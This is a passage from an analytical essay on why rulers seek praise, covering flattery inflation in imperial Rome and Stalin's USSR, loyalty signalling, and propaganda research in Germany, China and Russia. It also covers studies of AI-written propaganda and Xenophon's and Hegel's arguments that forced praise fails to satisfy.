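In China, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024) that more than 90% of people expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments. They regard the lower figures as an upper limit on real support, because some people may still have been too frightened to answer honestly. Artificial deflation, however, would make support look lower than it is. The gap of 20 to 40 points is harder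 to explain by miscounting than the gap in Russia, so a good deal of the Chinese support is probably feigned, but the amount is uncertain.

Like a secret ballot, a list experiment can't detect approval that is sincere but rests on propaganda.

### How praise inflates

Compelled praise also tends to become more extravagant. Márquez calls this flattery inflation, a term he took from Aloys Winterling's biography of the Roman emperor Caligula. In *Flattery Inflation* (2011), he explains how it worked in early imperial Rome.

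The emperor controlled the Praetorian Guard, enormous wealth and the best appointments. But he needed the 600 or so senators to command his legions and govern his provinces, and they were still supposed to be his social equals. A senator who wanted a post had to seem more loyal than other senators. He could do this by denouncing a colleague for treason or proposing some new honour for the emperor.

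Once an ambitious senator had proposed an honour, the others could hardly vote against it. An honour everyone had voted for no longer showed special loyalty, so the next ambitious senator had to propose something grander. Senators also could not go back to the old level of praise, because people would now take it as an insult.

The same thing happened to morning visits. Romans traditionally called on their friends and patrons in the morning, and a senator's status depended partly on how many visitors he had. Nobody could risk skipping the emperor's house, so hundreds of senators crowded into it every day and pretended to be his friends. By each trying to get ahead, they lowered the standing of the whole Senate.

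The emperors didn't necessarily enjoy this. Augustus, the first of them, kept it under control by living in a fairly small house and letting the Senate appear to make decisions, while hinting at what he wanted. His successor Tiberius hated flattery but was bad at hinting. He banned some honours, which Márquez compares to using price controls against ordinary inflation, but the bans didn't work well. Senators kept misjudging what he wanted, and other senators denounced them for it.

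Caligula eventually encouraged senators to inflate their praise. When they said he was like a god, he took them at their word and made them worship him. Márquez thinks this had a political purpose, since senators who had humiliated themselves in public had less standing to oppose him. But it also gave them a reason to hate him, and conspirators killed him after less than four years in power.

Soviet regional officials in the 1930s also tried to win patrons by naming places after leaders in Moscow, according to the historian Malte Rolf, whose work Márquez summarises. One university wanted to take the name of Lazar Kaganovich, an ally of Stalin, partly to get money for a new dormitory. A medical institute hoped that Vyacheslav Molotov's name would help it win the right to award doctorates. During Stalin's purges, a party committee in Voronezh tried to get Kaganovich to attend a festival in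 his honour because its members feared for their positions.

Eventually almost every institution had a leader's name, so the honor no longer set an institution apart. But officials couldn't stop, because an institution without a leader's name had become almost unthinkable. When the purges reached some of the leaders, officials had to rename institutions again, with fewer safe names to choose from. Rolf found that the leaders tolerated requests to use their names, and may have welcomed them, but did not start them. A great deal of praise for a ruler is therefore weak evidence that he asked for it.

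In August 2025, Steve Witkoff, an American envoy, told President Donald Trump at a cabinet meeting that he was "the single finest candidate since the Nobel Peace award was ever talked about". *Flattery inflation* (Farrell, 2025) uses Márquez's theory to explain such remarks. Witkoff would look ridiculous to many people outside the room, which makes his praise a more convincing sign of loyalty. If several officials compete for the president's favour, each has a reason to go further than the last. Showing that praise is escalating would require comparing what officials said over several years rather than citing one remark.

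There is also evidence that people praise rulers for different reasons in different systems. In *Playing the Sycophant Card*, Baturo, Khokhlov and Tolstrup (2025) analysed almost 1,000 annual speeches by Russian governors. The governors who praised Putin most tended to be politically or economically vulnerable, or to lack other career options, and they stayed in office longer.

Zeng, Zhang and Zeng, in *Thank You, President*, looked for the same pattern in more than 90,000 posts about Trump by 276 Republican members of Congress and found little sign of it. Senior members with safe seats were often more likely to flatter him, and evangelical Protestants praised him more than others did. Zeng and colleagues think the praise expresses a shared identity and that fear explains little of it. That is plausible for members of Congress, who are elected by voters, but an envoy like Witkoff owes his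 job to the president.

### Can a ruler use praise to sort people?

Absurd praise may help a ruler find out who is loyal, because giving it is embarrassing. The political scientist Victor Shih made this argument in 2008 in a study of what he called "nauseating" displays of loyalty in China. Communist Party officials had frowned on leader cults since Mao's death, so an official who grovelled in public lost his colleagues' respect. Rival factions would also not want him if his patron fell. An official with doubts about his patron would therefore be less willing to grovel.

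Shih counted how often provincial newspapers promoted the "Three Represents", the slogan of China's leader Jiang Zemin, between 2000 and 2004. Newspapers in provinces run by Jiang's protégés promoted it more. This fits the idea that Jiang used the campaign to check on his followers.

In *Changing Manners of Displaying Loyalties through Ideological Campaigns in post-Deng China*, Jinghan Zeng repeated the exercise for 2005 to 2012, under Hu Jintao, and found that Hu's protégés were instead less likely than other officials to promote his "Scientific Outlook of Development". Zeng suggests that they had other ways to prove their loyalty, such as votes in the Central Committee, while officials without connections used the campaign to attract Hu's attention. Jiang also had more need than Hu to check on his followers, because he started out as a weak leader whom many expected to fall. If Zeng is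 right, loud praise came mostly from insiders under Jiang and from outsiders under Hu, so nobody could judge an official's loyalty from praise alone.

Crabtree, Kern and Siegel (2020), in *Cults of personality, preference falsification, and the dictator's dilemma*, offer a more general model. They assume that people dislike saying things they don't believe, but that loyal people mind less because they nearly believe the praise already, and unscrupulous people mind less because they are comfortable with lying.

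Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an official can get a job worth 5 units to him by announcing that the president is the country's greatest scientist. Saying this causes 1 unit of discomfort for a believer, 2 for a careerist and 8 for an honest sceptic. The sceptic keeps quiet, so the president learns that everyone who spoke is either a believer or a careerist.

A year later, everyone has heard the claim so often that the sceptic's embarrassment at repeating it is only 4 units. He says it too, so the president needs a more embarrassing claim to get the same information. Threats also make the sceptic join in. If he would also lose a current job worth 6 units by staying silent, he will speak up even when his embarrassment is 8 units. So a ruler who wants to use praise to sort people has to keep making it more extreme without making it compulsory.

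The president still can't tell the believers from the careerists, which is why Márquez originally thought cults were no use for sorting people. In *Unscrupulous Flattery* (2020), he accepts part of Crabtree and colleagues' answer, which is that a dictator needs both types. The dictator can have believers run his newspapers and careerists run his prisons, since careerists, who will say anything, may also be willing to do anything. If each type also prefers the job he would give it, how much each person takes part in the cult can help him decide where to put them.

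Márquez doubts that this was the main purpose of the best-known cults. Stalin already knew that his senior colleagues were ruthless, because he had watched them crush peasant revolts. Kaganovich, who seems to have been sincerely in awe of Stalin, flattered him heavily and survived. But Lavrentiy Beria, who would probably have betrayed anyone, ended up running the secret police. In China, Mao's defence minister Lin Biao was a chief promoter of the Mao cult but had no illusions about Mao, and Mao remained suspicious of him.

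The sorting model also assumes that the ruler wants praise only for the information in it. A ruler who enjoys praise will find it harder to tell the loyal from the merely unscrupulous. So Crabtree and colleagues stress that dictators must not believe their own propaganda.

### Cults as a means of control

The ruler's opponents learn as little from forced praise as the ruler does, and they may need the information more. Someone who hates the ruler but sees everyone around him cheering doesn't know whether he has any allies. If rulers build cults to keep opponents uncertain in this way, the cults may have little to do with a desire for approval.

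The political scientist Lisa Wedeen developed this explanation in *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), based on her research in Syria under Hafez al-Assad. Official publications claimed that Assad was the country's "premier pharmacist". Wedeen found that Syrians didn't believe such claims, and neither did the officials who spread them. She argues that Assad's government only needed people to behave as if they revered him, which they did.

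She tells a story about a young soldier she calls M. A senior officer ordered M's unit to describe their dreams of the night before. One soldier said he had seen the leader's face in the sky and climbed ladders of fire to kiss it, and others described similar dreams. M said he had seen his mother as a prostitute in the officer's bedroom. The army beat and discharged him. The officer surely knew that the other soldiers had invented their dreams, but each had shown that he would humiliate himself on command and had watched the others do it.

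On this account, absurd praise is useful because everyone can see that the people repeating it are obeying, whereas people might repeat a believable compliment because they think it is true. Márquez told Victoria University of Wellington that audiences at Soviet speeches clapped for so long because nobody wanted to be the first to stop. People in the audience could see how frightened the others were, but couldn't tell who shared their views.

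In *Two Models of Political Leader Cults*, Márquez (2018) distinguishes cults that work as propaganda, by portraying the leader favorably, from cults that work as rituals of worship. Wedeen's explanation is mainly about ritual. *The Reverse Cargo Cult* offers another reason for rulers to tell lies that nobody believes, such as the Soviet Union's claims of 99.9% support in elections with one candidate. Citizens who catch their own leaders lying may decide that all politicians lie, which gives them less reason to want different leaders.

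Apparent popularity can also create some real popularity. In experiments within four surveys, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (*Endogenous Popularity*, 2022) varied what they told Russians about how popular Putin was, and this changed how many of them supported him. So a ruler who makes everyone cheer may win over some people who believe the cheering is sincere.

The historian Frank Dikötter also thinks that twentieth-century dictators used cults as tools for staying in power. The Independent Institute's review of his book approves of this explanation and contrasts it with the view that cults are the whims of megalomaniacs.

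### Lenin and Stalin

The cult of Lenin is good evidence that a personality cult doesn't require a vain leader. The historian Nina Tumarkin, whose book Márquez discusses, found that Lenin disliked flattery but reluctantly put up with some of it because it helped the new government. The cult grew much larger after he died in 1924. Party leaders embalmed his body and put it on display, although his widow objected publicly and Trotsky had argued against it. The cult benefited his successors, who could present themselves as his heirs.

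Stalin is a harder case because he may not have taken the worship personally. The historian Jan Plamper retells a story in which Stalin's son Vasily used the family name to get out of trouble after a drunken escapade. Stalin shouted that neither of them was Stalin and that "Stalin is Soviet power". If the story is accurate, he saw the man in the portraits as a political symbol. In 1938, he also told a children's publisher to burn a book of flattering stories about his childhood.

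However, in his 1956 speech denouncing Stalin, Nikita Khrushchev said that Stalin had added praise of himself to his own official biography, including a statement that he never showed a hint of vanity. The biographer Robert Tucker argued that Stalin deeply needed others to see him as a hero, and that the cult served this need as well as his politics.

Stalin's modesty is weak evidence for either side. He might have meant it, but he also knew that a modest hero is more appealing, and his subordinates would have praised him for it. Khrushchev had helped build the cult, so he had good reason to blame it all on Stalin's character.

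### Nero's applause

The control explanation fits Nero much less well. He ruled Rome from AD 54 to 68 and liked to sing in public. The biographer Suetonius writes that when Nero performed in Naples, he was charmed by the rhythmic clapping of some visitors from Alexandria and sent for more of them. He then recruited young men from the equestrian order, the rank below the senators, and more than 5,000 strong young commoners to learn the Alexandrian styles of clapping, known as the bees, the roof tiles and the bricks. Their leaders earned 400,000 sesterces each, the minimum wealth required for equestrian rank.

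Nero used threats as well as money. According to the historian Tacitus, soldiers stood among the seats at games in AD 65 and hit people who clapped out of time or fell silent. Visitors from country towns, who didn't know the routines, got tired and spoiled the rhythm. Spies noted who looked unhappy. One of Nero's freedmen scolded Vespasian, who later became emperor, for nodding off. Suetonius adds that nobody could leave while Nero was singing, and that some people reportedly pretended to be dead so they would be carried out.

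Tacitus and Suetonius wrote about half a century later, and both despised Nero. Tacitus was a senator, and Nero had killed and humiliated senators. The story about pretending to be dead sounds like a joke that Suetonius was happy to repeat. The organised clappers are more credible because both men describe them, though they may have shared some sources. Some of the applause was probably sincere. Tacitus grudgingly says that the city crowd seemed to be enjoying itself and perhaps was, and Suetonius reports that people put flowers on Nero's tomb for years.

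Nero's singing suggests that he wanted more than obedience. Upper-class Romans looked down on performers, so every concert lowered his standing among the people who commanded his armies. Suetonius says that he was terrified of the judges at singing contests, addressed them with great deference and followed the rules scrupulously. No judge would have dared to let him lose. During his tour of Greece, the year before he lost his throne, the freedman he had left in charge of Rome wrote that he was needed at home. Nero replied that the man should want him to come back worthy of Nero.

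He may still have performed for political reasons, since ordinary Romans loved shows and he may have wanted their support against the Senate. But his nerves and long absence look more like signs that he badly wanted people to admire his singing.

### What could tell the two explanations apart

Nero's tour suggests one test of a ruler's motive, whether they will give up power or safety for praise. A ruler who wants admiration might, but one who uses praise only for control has no reason to.

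If cults are for control, they should grow when a ruler faces rivals and shrink when he no longer does. Márquez, in a passage that Farrell quotes, links the rise of Stalin's cult to the crisis over collective farming and to Stalin's struggle for control of the Politburo. He also says that Francisco Franco's cult in Spain peaked during the civil war and the years just after it. Both cases favour the control explanation. But Stalin's cult was still enormous in 1949, when he had no serious rival and the whole Soviet bloc celebrated his seventieth birthday. He may have imagined rivals, or he may have enjoyed the celebrations. Flattery inflation could also have kept the cult going without his encouragement, since no official would have wanted to be the first to send a smaller present.

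The best evidence of why rulers demand praise would come from what they do in private. Forced praise frightens opponents only if they can see it, so a ruler who cares only about control should be bored by private compliments. If he saves letters of praise in his desk, rereads good reviews or asks a servant how his speech went, he probably wants the approval for its own sake. Archives and memoirs sometimes record such behavior. Public records of statues, birthdays and applause can't settle the question, because vain and calculating rulers would leave much the same records.

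## How propaganda produces sincere approval

A ruler who wants people to admire him in private as well as in public needs them to mean it. Threats rarely achieve this, but propaganda can. A woman who tells her sister over dinner that the president saved the economy is giving her real opinion, even if she got it from a television channel he controls.

Talgatova (2026) reviews research on how autocrats control information and argues that their methods, such as censoring news, recruiting influencers and running fake accounts, all aim to stop people from forming an accurate picture of the world.

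### Controlling the news

Some of the best evidence on the effects of political news comes from Germany around 1930, because control of the radio changed hands. Until 1929, German stations mostly broadcast music, plays and lectures. The democratic Weimar government then added political news that favoured its own side, and it kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the stations, which broadcast Nazi propaganda for the five weeks before the March election.

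*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with and without radio. Families who bought radios may have had different politics from those who didn't, so the researchers also estimated signal strength from the terrain and the transmitters' position and power. A hill that blocks a signal is unlikely to affect people's votes in any other way.

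While the Weimar government controlled the radio, broadcasts reduced the Nazi vote. The Nazis won 18.2% in September 1930, and Adena and colleagues estimate that they would have won 22.3% without radio. In March 1933 the effect reversed. The Nazis won 43.9%, compared with an estimated 41.0% without radio. The difference of 2.9 points is about a quarter of their gain since the previous November.

The Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings in those weeks, so fear probably influenced some votes. But fear would explain the radio effect only if the intimidation was worse where reception was better.

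Listeners didn't believe everything they heard. To measure anti-Semitism under the dictatorship, Adena and colleagues counted letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and early deportations of Jews, which mostly followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. Radio propaganda increased both in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, such as towns where people had attacked Jews during the Black Death, but reduced both where anti-Semitism had historically been low. If the broadcasts had only told people that they could persecute Jews without being punished, they should not have reduced persecution anywhere. So at least part of their effect came from changing what people thought, in one direction or the other.

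Propaganda may work best on people who already half agree with it. Shirikov (2023) argues that researchers have overemphasized persuasion, and that Russian state media earn trust by affirming what their supporters already believe. If so, many of a ruler's admirers watch state media because they already admire him, and watching gives them little reason to stop admiring him.

### Claiming credit and shifting blame

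Censorship works badly on things that people can see for themselves. In Stats and Stories' *How Autocrats Use Statistics*, the political scientist Arturas Rozenas describes a study he and Denis Stukal did of Channel One, a state-controlled Russian television channel. They expected the channel to hide bad economic news, but found no sign of this in more than 300,000 news reports over 17 years.

According to Rozenas, Russian state media hide protests and official corruption. He thinks they treat the economy differently because people can see for themselves that groceries cost more and their neighbours can't find work, whereas someone in a distant province may not know about a protest in St Petersburg.

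Channel One reported the bad economic news but mostly blamed it on outside forces, such as the world economy or the United States. It attributed about a quarter of the good news to Putin, while the share of bad news it attributed to him was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Every figure in such reports can be accurate. Suppose the price of oil rises one year and falls the next, and the channel credits the president with the rise and blames Washington for the fall. A viewer who remembers both reports will think the president helped the economy and foreigners damaged it. Because the channel reported the bad year, she may also think it is honest.

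Rozenas and Stukal measured only what the channel broadcast, so their study doesn't show what viewers concluded from it. But Rozenas describes evidence that Russian television can change votes. In 2014 Ukraine banned Russian channels from its cable networks, but some people near the border could still receive the analogue signal, depending partly on the local landscape. Those who received and watched Russian television were more likely to vote for pro-Russian parties. Rozenas doesn't think anyone can establish whether this changed the election result.

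### Schooling

Schools can reach people before they have firm political opinions. Between 2004 and 2010, almost all of China's provinces introduced new high-school politics textbooks, and the government said openly that it wanted to shape students' beliefs. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University to find out whether the textbooks had done so.

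Because provinces changed their textbooks in different years, two students from the same province who started high school a year apart could have studied different ones. Their opinions might also differ because one was older, so the researchers compared the gap in their opinions with the gap between students of the same ages from provinces where the textbooks hadn't changed in that period.

Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more and thought bribery was less common. They also thought China was more democratic and were warier of unrestrained democracy and free markets, as the government had intended. These effects were about 10% to 20% of a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to between the 54th and 58th percentile. The median persuasion rate was 8%, which means that for a typical question, about eight in every hundred students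 who wouldn't otherwise have held the government's preferred view came to hold it.

Some of the lessons failed. The books didn't significantly strengthen students' sense of national identity, and support for protecting the environment fell slightly.

The students might have been giving safe answers, but those who had used the old books had the same reasons to be careful. Many in both groups were also willing to say they distrusted the police or their local government. The new books had no effect on trust in banks, charities or people in general, so they didn't simply make students more trusting.

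An 8% persuasion rate is modest for three years of lessons. But these students attended a university known for its liberal opinions and could read other views online, and some had finished high school several years earlier.

### Keeping critics out of view

A ruler who jails a critic for criticising him gives people a reason to wonder whether the critic was right. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) describes how dictators have avoided this by charging opponents with nonpolitical crimes, such as adultery, stealing street art and illegal elk hunting. Ceaușescu told his security chief to arrest dissidents as embezzlers or speculators.

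Rulers have silenced media owners in similar ways. When an aide to Peru's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, suggested sending death threats to a television magnate, Montesinos replied, "We will not be so clumsy." Instead, he had the man stripped of his citizenship, so that he lost control of his station under the rules against foreign ownership of the media. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán withheld state advertising from critical radio stations, which left them vulnerable to takeover by his allies.

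China also blocks many foreign news websites. People can get around the block with cheap software, but few do. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) studied 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave a random subset free access to this software for 18 months. Nearly half of these students never used it, and almost none of those who did use it spent time on blocked news sites.

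Some students also received small rewards for visiting Western news sites over four months. They kept reading these sites after the rewards stopped, and about 23% later paid to keep their access. By the end, they rated their trust in China's central government about a fifth lower than students without this exposure did (1.58 points on a ten-point scale). They were also less satisfied with the government's handling of politics and the economy. More of them planned to study abroad, but they weren't more likely to report having protested.

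So the students' trust had depended partly on what they hadn't read. Their new opinions weren't necessarily all more accurate. For example, they predicted that the Shanghai stock index would end the year at about 3,046, but it ended at 3,307. They had moved from a selection of news that favoured the government to one that was often critical of it.

The information also spread slowly. If one student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Chen and Yang calculate that giving many more students free access would change little, but that also giving every student the same encouragement would eventually inform the whole student population. On this view, the censorship works largely because people don't expect the censored news to be worth reading.

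### Informational autocracy

Guriev and Treisman argue that methods like these let some dictators survive with much less violence than Stalin or Mao used. They call such a ruler an informational autocrat. He stays in power by convincing most people that he is competent, so they don't want to overthrow him. Their examples include Putin, Orbán, Hugo Chávez of Venezuela and Alberto Fujimori of Peru. They regard Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore as a pioneer of the method.

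*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) models this formally. The ruler is either competent or incompetent. A small, well-informed elite knows which, but the public has to judge from its living standards, propaganda and what the elite says. If the public decides he is incompetent, it overthrows him. He can spend money on propaganda, censorship, police or buying the elite's silence, but that leaves less for living standards.

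They describe the public's mistake as rational, and a simplified example shows how it could be. Suppose there are 100 countries, half of them with competent rulers. Informed people speak out in the 50 badly run countries, except in ten where the ruler has quietly silenced them. People therefore hear no serious criticism in 60 countries, 50 of which have competent rulers. Someone who knows only this, and hears no criticism, is right to be 83% confident that her ruler is competent, even though in ten of those 60 countries she is wrong.

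If everyone knew that 45 of the 50 incompetent rulers silenced their critics, hearing no criticism would be much weaker evidence of a ruler's competence. Citizens would hear none in 95 countries, the 50 with competent rulers and the 45 with censorship, so a citizen who heard none should be only 53% confident that her ruler is competent. An informational autocrat therefore has to hide the censorship as well as the bad news.

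Guriev and Treisman tested this with surveys from more than 120 countries between 2006 and 2017, using a university degree as a rough sign of belonging to the informed elite. Where the press was free, people with and without degrees were equally likely to say so. As censorship increased, people without degrees became more likely than graduates to think the media were free, and the gap reached almost eight percentage points.

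In authoritarian countries, graduates were also less likely than other people to approve of the leadership, though in established democracies they were more likely to approve of it. Graduates in authoritarian countries were more satisfied with their own lives, so general unhappiness doesn't explain their lower approval. The pattern fits the theory, but graduates differ from other people in more than what they know. They may care more about political freedom, or be less afraid to tell an interviewer that they disapprove.

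Guriev and Treisman also compared leaders' speeches. Words related to violence made up 1.41% of the speeches of old-style dictators such as Hitler and Stalin, compared with 0.51% for five informational autocrats and 0.65% for democratic leaders. The informational autocrats talked about the economy more than twice as much as the old-style dictators. Five leaders is a small sample, but the difference is large.

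A ruler who depends on seeming competent is vulnerable to a recession, because people who have lost their jobs know it. He can blame foreigners, as Channel One did, but that may not work forever. Violence can also ruin his image if people find out about it. In 2000 a tape seemed to implicate Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, in the killing of a journalist. The tape set off protests that eventually led to the Orange Revolution.

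Economic success creates a different problem for rulers, because more people go to university as a country gets richer, and it costs more to buy off or censor them all. Guriev and Treisman think this eventually makes democracy the only stable outcome, as in Taiwan. But a ruler who is failing to persuade people can also go back to using force. They suggest this may have happened in Turkey, where the government detained tens of thousands of people after the attempted coup of 2016.

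### Propaganda written by AI

Artificial intelligence reduces the labour that propaganda requires. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, to write articles making the same claims as propaganda from covert campaigns that investigators had linked to Iran or Russia. Among Americans who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the claims, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version.

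Propagandists have since used such tools themselves. Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a website with ties to Russia that began using AI to produce its articles (*Generative propaganda*, 2025). The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

AI can also argue with each person individually. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Conversations changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a short written message from the same AI did. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

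None of these experiments tested whether an autocrat could use AI to make his own citizens admire him. Also, the participants read or chatted because researchers asked them to. Chen and Yang's students ignored foreign news even when it was free, and people might ignore a government chatbot too, unless it was useful for something else.

### Propaganda that isn't meant to persuade

Much official propaganda seems too crude to persuade anyone, but the political scientist Haifeng Huang argues that it can still help a government by showing that it is powerful enough to make everyone sit through it. His argument resembles Wedeen's explanation of the Assad cult, though Huang tested his with surveys.

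In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), Huang studied students who had to take political education courses at a Chinese university. Those who knew the official messages better weren't more satisfied with the government, but they were more likely to believe that it could keep society under control. UC Merced, where Huang then taught, suggests this "might be exactly the point". These students were also less willing to take part in dissent.

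Huang's result seems to conflict with Cantoni and colleagues' finding that textbooks did persuade students. Their study is stronger evidence of cause and effect, because the year a student started school determined which textbooks she used. Huang compared students by how well they had learned the material, and those who learned it well may have already differed from the rest. The type of material may also matter. The new textbooks gave students facts about Chinese institutions, and used the word "election" 120 times, compared with twice in the old ones. A detailed account of village elections might persuade students who would dismiss a slogan.

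In later experiments, Huang (2018) found that crude propaganda made people less willing to protest but gave them a worse opinion of the regime. A ruler who only wants obedience might accept that tradeoff, at least for a while, but one who wants admiration has a reason to prefer subtler propaganda.

Propaganda may also discourage people who don't believe it by making them think others do. Huang and Cruz (2022) found evidence in *Propaganda, Presumed Influence, and Collective Protest* that it can control dissent more effectively this way than by changing people's own views. Someone who laughs at the evening news may still stay away from a protest because she expects her neighbours to believe it. The ruler then benefits from seeming popular, even though she thinks no better of him.

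### Has the ruler earned sincere approval?

Suppose a mayor controls the only newspaper in his town. It credits him with a hospital that the national government paid for, and it doesn't report that he gave the bus contract to his cousin. The residents' admiration for him is sincere, but he hasn't earned it, because they wrongly believe that he is honest and that he built the hospital.

The mayor may have earned some of their approval, perhaps by repairing the roads. One way to judge how much is to ask what the residents would think of him if they knew all the facts, including how he gets his good press. Chen and Yang's experiment gives a rough idea of what such a test might find. The students who read foreign news still trusted the central government about four fifths as much as the others did. That fraction may differ from the share of trust the government had earned, because eighteen months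 of access to foreign news may not undo years of schooling, and foreign newspapers also choose what to report.

The test works less well when propaganda has changed people's standards. A student whose textbook taught her to be wary of unrestrained democracy might learn everything about the censorship and still approve of it. All schools teach some values, so learning hers at school doesn't make her approval counterfeit. It matters more whether she could also hear from people who disagreed. Democratic politicians exaggerate their achievements too, and Guriev and Treisman admit that public relations is hard to distinguish from propaganda. But a democratic politician's rivals can answer him, so the support he keeps has survived at least some criticism.

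A ruler who frightens people into praising him has some chance of noticing that the praise is insincere. He knows he has a secret police force, and he may see people glance at each other before they clap. If his spies listen to private conversations, they will hear something different from the speeches. If the mayor checked in the same way, he would only become more confident, because the residents praise him at home as well as in public, and even an honest adviser would tell him he is popular. To discover the problem, he would have to compare what the residents believe about him with what he has done.

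He is badly placed to do that because he is judging his own performance, as were the chief executives in Park and colleagues' study, who believed their flatterers too readily. Knowing that he controls the newspaper may not help, because he can tell himself he is only keeping out lies. The Russian government, for example, says its censorship protects people from extremism.

A ruler may also see propaganda, like everyone else. Dmitry Skorobutov, a former editor at the state television channel Rossiya-1, says that its parent company began making special news programmes for Putin after the Moscow protests that started in 2011. Charter97 (2026) reports that staff called the project "The Main Viewer" and that the programmes contained almost no bad news. According to United24 Media's *Russian State Television Fed Putin a Version of Reality*, the aim was to show him a prosperous Russia with himself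 as its benevolent president.

This account comes from one man, Skorobutov, who is now an opposition journalist, and the outlets that repeated it are hostile to Putin. Putin presumably has other sources of information too. But if the account is accurate, he could have compared the public's good opinion of him with the news he watched and found that they agreed, because the same company had helped produce both.

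## Whether bought or forced praise still satisfies

The pleasure of praise depends partly on why people gave it. In wireheading, by contrast, a rat with an electrode in its brain gets the reward whatever it believes. A cook who hears that the guests loved her dinner will enjoy the news less if she finds out that her husband paid them to say so. If powerful people discount praise in the same way, they gain little by buying or forcing it, and their drive for approval is partly protected against such manipulation. If they don't, manufactured approval is much closer to wireheading.

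### A tyrant's complaint

The Greek writer Xenophon argued against forced praise in *Hiero*, written in the fourth century BC. The work is an imagined conversation, set around 474 BC, between Hiero, the tyrant of Syracuse in Sicily, and the poet Simonides. Hiero was a private citizen before he took power, so Simonides asks him whether a tyrant's life or a private citizen's is more pleasant.

In Xenophon's *Hiero*, the poet Simonides assumes that a tyrant must at least enjoy what he hears, since his courtiers praise everything he does and nobody insults him. The tyrant Hiero answers that he gets no pleasure from silence when he knows people are thinking ill of him, or from praise that sounds like flattery. Simonides concedes that the sweetest praise comes from people who are completely free.

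Xenophon's Hiero says love has the same problem. He is in love with a young man called Dailochus and wants his favours only if they are given willingly. A tyrant can't take a lover's kindness as a sign of affection, as an ordinary man can when he knows nothing forced it. Frightened people imitate affection as closely as they can, and those who claim to love a tyrant most are often plotting against him. His threats therefore spoil even the sincere affection he receives, because he can't tell it from the rest.

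Hiero makes one exception, saying that it would be a great pleasure to take something from an enemy by force. So a ruler may greatly enjoy making an old rival kneel and praise him, even though he knows the rival doesn't mean it. But he is enjoying the rival's defeat, which is a different pleasure from being admired.

Later, Simonides suggests that tyrants put up with all their troubles for the sake of honour. Everyone rises for them, makes way for them and obeys them, and he thinks no human pleasure comes closer to a god's than being honoured. Hiero replies that services done out of fear are not honours. People who have to stand when he enters aren't honouring him, and fear often leads people to give presents to a man they hate. He thinks a man is honoured when others see him as their benefactor and praise him without being made to.

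Simonides then asks why no tyrant has ever given up tyranny if it is so miserable. Hiero answers that a tyrant can't, because he could never repay everyone he has robbed, serve all the prison terms he has imposed, or give up a life for each person he has killed. He adds that if hanging oneself is ever worthwhile, a tyrant has the most to gain from it.

It's a good question, because people's choices are usually better evidence than their complaints. But if a ruler expects his enemies to kill him once he steps down, his staying in power is weak evidence that he enjoys the applause. Hiero does exaggerate the difficulty of stepping down. The Roman dictator Sulla, who had killed thousands of his opponents, retired in 79 BC and died of natural causes. Few others have tried it, perhaps out of fear and perhaps because they liked their position more than Hiero claims to.

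In the rest of the dialogue, Simonides advises Hiero to win people's goodwill by spending his money on the city, and to award prizes himself but leave punishments to others. The spending would make people better off, but the advice about punishments is closer to what Channel One did for Putin.

Hiero's misery may not be sincere within the story. Strauss (1948) suggested in *On Tyranny* that Hiero has a motive to make power look unattractive, because he fears what a man as clever as Simonides might do if he wanted it. The dialogue is better evidence of what a thoughtful Greek found plausible than of how tyrants feel.

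### Recognition from a slave

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel gave a different reason why a master might not be satisfied. In *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), he describes two people who each want the other to recognise him as a free and independent being. They fight, and the one who is more afraid of death gives in and becomes the other's slave. The winner has someone to recognise him, but he sees that person as little more than a tool, so the recognition is worth nothing to him.

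Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher who lectured on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s, made this argument central to his interpretation. *Introduction To the Reading of Alexandre Kojève* quotes his conclusion that "the Master never attains his end". The master enjoys not having to work, but he risked his life for recognition. The slave may eventually be better off, because he can find satisfaction in what he makes.

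Sincere praise would solve Hiero's problem, but even a slave's sincere praise wouldn't satisfy a master who still thinks of him as a slave. In Byrnes's account of Approval Reward, people similarly care little about the approval of anyone who seems unimportant to them.

Hegel's argument is weaker if the master has other people to impress. A Roman slave-owner could enjoy the respect of other slave-owners, and a dictator can seek it from foreign presidents. He may also value his subjects' opinions on some matters, as Nero was charmed by the crowd's applause even though he consulted it about little.

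In his review of Strauss's book, Kojève argued that Hiero and Hegel's master were in the same position (later editions include the review and Strauss's reply). He thought that a ruler who wants recognition needs people whose recognition is worth having, and so has a reason to free the slaves, emancipate women and educate everyone, and eventually to unite all of humanity in one state of equal citizens. If Kojève is right, the desire for approval should lead a powerful man to give others the freedom to refuse it.

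That seems too hopeful, because a ruler can want willing admirers without wanting to risk a refusal. According to First Things' *Masters and Slaves*, Kojève saw political history as a series of attempts by masters to make the people below them affirm their right to rule. Propaganda offers a ruler willing admirers at much less risk than emancipation does.

The two men also disagreed about what people want most, which Sakaï's *Le débat Strauss-Kojève autour de la vertu et de lʼhonneur* presents as a dispute over whether virtue or honour motivates human beings. Strauss followed the Greek philosophers in thinking that the best people care more about being good than about being honoured, and need the approval of only a few competent judges. Kojève objected that a small circle of like-minded people may simply share the same prejudices. His objection is stronger for a ruler, who can choose his judges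 and dismiss those he dislikes.

### Wanting to deserve praise

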